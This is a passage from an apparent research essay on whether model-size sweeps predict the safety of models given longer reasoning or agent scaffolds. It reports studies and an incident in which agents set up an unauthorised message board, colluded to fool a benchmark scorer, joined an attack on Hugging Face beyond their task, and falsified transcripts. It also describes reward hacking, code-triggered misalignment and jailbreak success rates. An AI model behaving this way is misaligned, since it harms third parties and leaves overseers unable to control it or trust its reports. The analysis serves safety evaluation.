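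Scaffolds affect models differently, so they can change which model looks safest. In *HarnessRisk* (2026), attacks on the same model succeeded more than four times as often in one scaffold as in another. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in a scaffold called Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 was the safest in two others. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) found that the choice of scaffold affects the safety of strong coding models more than that of weak ones. If this holds more widely, measuring scaffold effects in small models would underestimate them in large ones. The same benchmark also shows that capability is a poor guide to safety. In OpenAI's Codex scaffold, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol both completed 97.2% of the harmless versions of the tasks, but the attack success rates against them differed by 39.3 percentage points.

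*ActBench* (2026), by contrast, found that changing the model affected attack success much more than changing the scaffold, and concluded that safety depends mainly on the model. But the model it used to compare scaffolds failed on at least 73.7% of malicious tasks in every scaffold. The scaffolds could therefore differ by at most 26.3 points, which makes the comparison a weak test of how much scaffolds can matter. A model that resists attacks more often would leave more room for a difference.

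Scaffolds can also make a system safer. According to Gringras, Rosser and Foerster used an automated search to design multi-agent scaffolds for safety and reported a 79.4% improvement. As with reasoning length, a researcher cannot correct a size sweep by assuming that every scaffold makes behaviour worse.

### Safety training that works only in chat

A model trained to behave well may do so in chat but not in agent tasks, so testing it only in chat can make the training look more successful than it was. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported such a case in their study of how reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the scoring of its training tasks, can lead to much broader misalignment. According to Gringras's summary of their work, reinforcement learning from human feedback did not prevent that misalignment from appearing when the model moved from chat to agentic settings.

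In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with prompts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make models misaligned in unrelated conversations, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The models could then pass standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained code-related cues.

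The cue that triggers misaligned answers can be trivial. In a related experiment, the researchers trained models on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless examples. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, and GPT-4.1 to fewer than 2.1%. When a system prompt asked for the answer as Python text, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2%.

A coding scaffold is full of code and tool descriptions, so it could plausibly serve as such a cue. But Dubiński and colleagues did not test agents, and the failure that MacDiarmid and colleagues found may have a different cause. In either case the misalignment comes from training, but tests reveal it only in some contexts. If larger models in a series had the same hidden problem, a size sweep in ordinary chat could show good behaviour at every size.

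### Many agents at once

Some behaviour may arise only when agents can influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, intending each to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

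Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They then organised joint projects to fool the benchmark's automated scorer, and the attack grew out of one of these projects. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ran experiments to get information for the group, even though these could have made them fail their own tasks. METR also reports that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their work.

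Suppose that each of 20,000 agents has a one-in-10,000 chance of setting up a forbidden channel. The chance that at least one does so is about 86%. The calculation for independent steps covers that first action but not its effect on the other agents, which can then find a group that is already breaking the rules and inviting them to help. One agent's rare action can therefore change how hundreds of others tend to behave. Testing agents one at a time would probably miss the first action and would never show how a model responds to such an invitation.

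The incident is an example of such behaviour, but it was not an experiment. It involved several models, faulty tasks and a failure of isolation, with no control group to separate their effects. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied for much of the analysis on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions without explanation. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, so anyone who studies agents through their transcripts also needs a record that the agents cannot alter.

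## Whether a larger model can stand in for a longer-running one

Premise 3 would fail if behaviour depended only on capability. A researcher could then find a larger model as capable as a long-running agent and infer the agent's behaviour from that model's point on the size curve.

### The condition under which a size sweep would be enough

Let C(N, t, s) be the capability of a model of size N with reasoning budget t in scaffold s, and let R(N, t, s) again be its rate of some bad behaviour. A size sweep would be enough if a single function g linked the two for every combination:

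R(N, t, s) = g(C(N, t, s)).

A larger model can stand in for a longer-running one if behaviour at a given level of capability does not depend on whether that level came from size, test-time compute or scaffold. Suppose that making a model larger raises its score on a capability test by ten points and lowers its rate of unsafe answers by three points. If the condition holds, letting the original model reason long enough to gain the same ten points must also lower its rate of unsafe answers by three points.

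Even if the condition holds, the researcher is extrapolating g unless the sweep includes models as capable as the deployed system. The condition is also stricter than necessary, because a researcher could correct the size curve if longer reasoning always added the same known amount to R. But longer reasoning shifted R in opposite directions in Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, which rules out that correction.

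The condition also treats capability as one number, but a system can match a stronger model on one kind of task and fall far behind on another. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares five cheap models, given extra attempts or revisions, with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. On 100 programming problems, GPT-OSS-120B's score rose from 91% to 97% when it wrote two programs and kept the one that passed more of the public examples. That was about level with Opus 5.5, which scored 93%. On mathematics, however, GPT-OSS-120B's best score with any method was 58%, against 95% for Opus 5.5. On tasks that required operating apps, it never reached 10%, against 92.5% for Opus 5.5.

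Small details of the software also affect how capable a system looks. Yang and colleagues tested a method in which a model wrote three programs and then judged which was best. Across the five models, this scored 8.6 points lower than answering once, largely because the judging step often returned no usable choice. When the first available program was submitted in those cases, the method scored 3.6 points higher than answering once, with no extra compute. Anyone claiming that two systems are equally capable therefore has to name the tasks and the full procedure.

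### A test that matches systems on capability

The condition makes a prediction that an experiment can check directly:

1. Take a small and a large model from one family, trained in the same way.
2. Give the large model a short reasoning budget and measure its capability on several kinds of task.
3. Raise the small model's budget until it reaches the same scores.
4. Put the same safety questions to both, at those budgets and in the same scaffold.
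5. Compare the rates of bad behaviour.

If the condition holds, both models should give unsafe answers at the same rate. A small experiment often misses a real difference, so a non-significant result is not enough to show that the rates are equal. The researcher should decide in advance how large a gap would matter. If about 12% of answers are unsafe, for example, each model needs roughly 2,000 independent questions to measure the difference to within 2 percentage points.

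Comparisons of misalignment need matched controls because weak models can look misaligned when they are only making mistakes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) studies models that become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. It scores behaviours such as sycophancy and deception by whether an answer departs from a reference answer, and less capable models do this more often by accident. The study therefore paired each misaligned model with a control that had the same training settings and random seed but different training answers. Misalignment scores rose by 0.261 on average in the misaligned models and fell by 0.023 in the controls. Both groups had lost a similar amount of capability, so that loss could not explain the misalignment. A comparison of model size with reasoning time needs the same kind of control.

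Several studies come close to the matched test but match systems on something other than capability, or don't match them at all. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (Balaji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used models of 1.5 and 8 billion parameters that had learned to reason for a requested length, from 512 to 3,600 tokens. After safety training, both sizes gave safe answers to jailbreak requests more often as they reasoned for longer. The study matched systems on computing time, and compared models at full precision with compressed versions that store each weight in 8 bits.

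One of their comparisons does resemble the matched test, but it varies precision instead of size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, compressed to 8 bits and given 2,048 reasoning tokens, scored about the same as the full-precision version with 1,024, both on competition mathematics and on safety, where the gap was 1.4 points. The condition predicts this result. But the safety test had only 60 requests, so it could easily have missed a true gap of ten points. Also, 8-bit compression changes a model much less than a fivefold difference in size does.

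*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun et al., 2026) varied both model size and reasoning length. It gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The models recommended an option either immediately or after reasoning for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. Reasoning made honest recommendations more likely in Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters and in other families, and longer reasoning generally helped more. A defense of size sweeps needs this kind of consistency across sizes, but honesty could still decrease with model size even if reasoning increases it at every size.

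The likely mechanism behind the gain in honesty gives less support to the idea that a larger model can stand in for a longer-running one. Yuan and colleagues found that rewording the question, sampling again or adding random noise to the model's internal activity often turned dishonest answers into honest ones, while honest answers mostly stayed honest. They suggest that reasoning works in a similar way, by disturbing the model until it settles on its more stable answer. If so, the gain does not come from being more capable, and a larger model answering at once might not share it. The models also differed in which dilemmas reasoning helped with. The overlap between two models' lists of such dilemmas averaged 0.17, where 1 means identical lists.

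The SafeRBench study by Gao and colleagues ran the same Qwen3 weights with thinking on and off. Thinking raised risk in the smallest and largest models and lowered it in between. A capability score for each model in each mode would let researchers look for pairs matched on capability. The same scores would help interpret the WildJailbreak results for three Qwen3 models. In those results, unsafe answers fell steadily with size when thinking was off. With thinking on, they were more common at every size, and fell and then rose as size grew. If size and thinking both raise capability, a single curve relating capability to unsafe answers would have to change direction at least twice to fit all six results, which is possible but would make the curve useless for prediction.

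### An invented two-by-two example

The following figures are invented. They give the share of unsafe answers from two models at two reasoning lengths.

| | Smaller model | Larger model | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 10% | 5% | −5 points |
| Long reasoning | 12% | 15% | +3 points |
| Effect of longer reasoning | +2 points | +10 points | |

A sweep at the short budget would show the larger model giving half as many unsafe answers as the smaller one, while a sweep at the long budget would show it giving a quarter more. Each result is correct for its own budget, but neither would show that the trend reverses at the other. Averaging over the two budgets hides both trends, giving unsafe-answer rates of 11% for the smaller model and 10% for the larger one.

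A developer who ran the short sweep and then tested longer reasoning only on the smaller model, because it is cheaper to run, would see a 2-point increase. Adding that to the larger model's 5% gives a forecast of 7%, less than half the true figure of 15%.

If the smaller model with long reasoning is as capable as the larger model with short reasoning, the table also contains the matched test. Their rates are 12% and 5%, so in that case the condition fails.

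With 500 independent requests in each cell, the drop from 10% to 5% would be about three standard errors, but the rise from 12% to 15% would be only about 1.4. A researcher who tested each trend separately might well report that safety improves with size at short budgets and shows no clear trend at long ones. The 8-point difference between the two trends would be almost three standard errors, so comparing them directly gives a clearer answer than testing the long-budget trend alone.

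### Converting test-time compute into training compute

One reply is that researchers can already convert the benefit of a scaffold into training compute. Compute-equivalent gain expresses the benefit of a tool or a prompt as a multiple of training compute, and a size sweep can cover a wide range of training compute. An agent whose scaffold is worth a factor of ten would then match a model further along the sweep, trained with ten times the compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes a simple version of this idea, in which doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. If only the product of the two matters, size and reasoning time are interchangeable.

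That paper also allows that compute used to run a model might differ in kind from compute used to train it, and the measured rate at which one substitutes for the other varies. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites work on the board game Hex in which the two traded off at a regular rate, but notes that in language models the best ratio depends on the model's scale and the task's difficulty. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compared larger ordinary models with smaller ones trained to reason. On general multiple-choice tasks, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model used a fifth of the training compute of a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model and reached about the same accuracy. On open-ended tasks that demand reasoning, the two kinds of model were about equally efficient.

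Even if someone found a single exact rate for converting between model size and running time that held for every task, the rate would still come from matching capability scores. To conclude that the two systems also behave alike, one must assume that behaviour depends only on capability, so the rate cannot be evidence for that condition.

Models from different developers can behave very differently at similar capability. In *No More, No Less* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 73% and 70% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. But when the study measured whether agents used relevant hints in their surroundings while ignoring unrelated instructions, GPT-5.5 scored 23% and Opus 4.7 scored 72%. GPT-5.5 was the best model at using hints, but it often carried out the unrelated instructions too.

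*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) measured how well models worked out which task they were supposed to do, and found that 39% of the variation between models on two benchmarks was independent of their ability to do the tasks. The evidence was weaker on one of the benchmarks (p = 0.055). Both studies show that behaviour does not depend on capability alone, so anyone who assumes it does within a single model family needs evidence. Neither study shows that size and reasoning time produce different behaviour at equal capability, because the models differ in training.

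The conversion is useful for forecasting capability. Davidson and colleagues recommend that safety policies include a "safety buffer", restricting a model before it becomes dangerous, because later tools and scaffolds will make it more capable. But an average rate may mislead even in forecasting. Eli and Joel, in an early write-up for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, extended the analysis to changes over time and concluded that the data were insufficient. They recommend testing dangerous capabilities directly instead of relying on compute-equivalent gain, and measuring how well enhancements combine.

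### Whether scaffolds only draw out what the weights hold

Another reply is that alignment is a property of the weights. Every word an agent writes comes from the same weights as a one-line answer, and selecting the best of n answers can make an output at most n times as likely as it would be in a single answer. On this view, a scaffold reveals what the model was already disposed to do, so testing the weights is enough to test the agent.

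In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested four open reasoning models, with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters, on harmful and harmless requests. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether each model would eventually refuse, using its internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and sampled several answers from that point, the answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Most of the reasoning therefore seems to carry out a decision that the model has already made or nearly made.

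The classifier learned from the final answers of models that had reasoned, using their internal activity in thinking mode. But a size sweep without reasoning records what the same weights do in another mode; it doesn't read that decision from the weights. The researchers found that switching modes changed the usual outcome for up to 30% of requests. If the weights hold both behaviours, that is a reason to test them in both modes. Some models trained on insecure code behave well until a prompt resembles their training material, which is likewise a reason to test them with such prompts.

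The reply also leaves out information that enters from outside the model. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly. This added 25.2 percentage points when the software marked each answer correct or incorrect, and 9.3 when it did not. The weights were identical, and the marks were the only extra information. Other agents' messages, error reports and web pages bring in far more. The weights determine how a model responds to such material, but a test has to include the material to measure the response.

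### Whether the effects are too small to matter

In many experiments, reasoning made little difference to safety. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) reports nearly identical rates of obedience to steering prompts at medium and high reasoning effort. Ri and colleagues found that switching thinking on left most outcomes unchanged, and Gema and colleagues saw flat or noisy trends on most of the Perez question sets they used. In most of these cases, it would have been roughly right to assume that reasoning length has no effect and to use a size sweep without adjustment.

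Some of the null results, however, come from weak experiments. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 at every effort setting and found no effect on its choices between two options. But the model never reasoned at the two lowest settings, and even at the highest it reasoned on only about a fifth of the prompts. If reasoning shifted the answers by 15 points whenever it happened, the overall shift would be only 3 points, which a modest experiment would miss. A study of reasoning effort should report how much the model actually reasoned.

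An average can also stay flat while individual outcomes change. If reasoning turns 10% of a model's refusals into compliance and an equal number of compliant answers into refusals, the refusal rate stays the same. The direction of the net change also varies between models. In Ri and colleagues' experiments, thinking made the Qwen, Olmo and Phi models more compliant with both harmful and harmless requests, but made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both.

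Reasoning effort can also have large effects. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) examines whether an instruction to pursue profit makes models more permissive. In a preliminary follow-up, the instruction's effect on o4-mini was about 20 percentage points at low and default reasoning effort, but 3 points at high effort. Models that had resisted the instruction in the main experiment resisted it at every setting, so testing only those models would have shown no effect of reasoning. Longer reasoning made o4-mini safer in this test, whereas Qwen3-8B refused less often under jailbreaks when it reasoned.

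*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with and without reasoning, and shows how much the prompt can matter. On ordinary prompts, the reasoning version's safety score was 45 points lower with no worked examples in the prompt and 30 points higher with five. The two versions are separate checkpoints, so the gap includes the effect of reasoning training, but no single correction could fit both results.

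The effect of reasoning also looks less small when compared with the effect of model size. Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters lowered Qwen3's unsafe answers on WildJailbreak by 4.5 points with thinking off, while switching on thinking raised them by 3 to 11 points, depending on size. If the size effect is worth measuring, so is the reasoning effect. The reply holds for plain harmful requests, where refusal hardly changed in several studies, but a size sweep cannot identify which behaviours are exceptions.

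### Whether the fault lies only in practice

Finally, one could accept the evidence but conclude only that past size sweeps were incomplete. Researchers could add the reasoning budget as a second variable. Changing it on an existing model takes one setting, while training a new model to extend a size sweep is expensive.

Adding reasoning budgets and scaffolds to a sweep is largely the right response to the three-premise argument, because its conclusion concerns sweeps that vary only size. The cost is modest for single answers. Five sizes, five budgets and three scaffolds make 75 combinations, or 150,000 runs at 2,000 questions each. In the study by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about five cents per mathematics problem when it answered once. At that price, the whole grid would cost less than $8,000. At $10 per run, the average for AISI's cyber tasks at the 50-million-token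 limit, it would cost $1.5 million.

Some difficulties remain however much a researcher spends. Scaffolds have no natural order, so a researcher can test some of them but cannot fit a trend and extend it to next year's scaffold. Small models may also be unable to do the long tasks. Four of the five cheap models in Yang and colleagues' study solved none of the 30 terminal tasks. A model that cannot get far into a task has few chances to misbehave late in it, so its low rate of bad behaviour is weak evidence of how a larger model would behave. Researchers also cannot test the combination that worries them most today, a model larger than any now available running for longer than any current test.

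### How far the tests reach

The gap in length between safety and capability tests looks very large when measured in tokens. The table gives the largest budgets in several of the studies.

| Study | What the budget counts | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Balaji and colleagues, safety and skill | Reasoning tokens per answer | 3,600 |
| Zhou and colleagues, mathematics and science | Reasoning tokens per answer | 16,000 |
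| Gema and colleagues, accuracy and safety | Reasoning tokens requested per answer | 16,384 |
| McFadyen and colleagues, main benchmarks | All tokens per attempt | 5 to 30 million |
| The same study, capture-the-flag tasks | All tokens per attempt | 50 million |
| The same study, simulated network attack | All tokens per attempt | 100 million |

Fifty million tokens is about 3,000 times 16,384, but the two figures cover different things. The safety sweep's figure includes only the reasoning a model writes before one answer. AISI's totals include everything the model reads and writes over the whole task, including its reasoning, with the conversation counted again each time the model rereads it. An agent that starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation at each of 100 steps reads about 5.2 million tokens in total, although it writes at most 100,000.

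The gap between the safety sweep and the capability tests may vanish for a single chain of reasoning. In AISI's main benchmarks, each call to the model had a limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens, almost the same as the top budget in the safety sweep. But the capability tests involve many more calls, actions and results within one task. A safety sweep would therefore need long tasks with tools to resemble them, even if it raised its limit to 50 million reasoning tokens per answer.

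Other ways of counting can be just as misleading. Hägele and colleagues measured the length of software tasks by number of actions, total output and reasoning tokens. Because of how the test software worked, Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned only before its first action, so a long run could look short when measured by reasoning tokens. Reports should give the reasoning per call, the number of calls and the total separately.

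A sweep that varies test-time compute also has to stop somewhere, and anyone who uses a system beyond that point has to extrapolate. People have a reason to go further, since all ten models in AISI's capture-the-flag tests were still improving at 50 million tokens. But trends can reverse beyond the tested range. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on competition mathematics peaked at about 12,000 reasoning tokens and then fell. They describe 8,000 as the typical maximum in earlier work, so a study that stopped there would have shown only the rise. Their result is about accuracy rather than safety and comes from just 60 problems, but safety trends are no more certain to continue.

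Long runs can also involve events that never occur in short ones. In AISI's main tests, the software replaced older parts of the record with a summary once the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. If a summary left out a restriction the user set early on, the agent might break that restriction from then on. A sweep whose longest run is 100,000 tokens would contain no summaries, so no curve fitted to its results could predict their effect.

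Detecting rare failures also takes many long runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs, a researcher needs about 3,000 runs of one model in one scaffold, which would cost $30,000 at $10 per run.

Test-time compute has one practical advantage over size. A company that hosts its own model can stop every run at the longest budget it has tested, so it doesn't have to extrapolate to longer runs. It cannot do the same for a model whose weights it has released, because anyone who downloads them can choose their own budget and scaffold.
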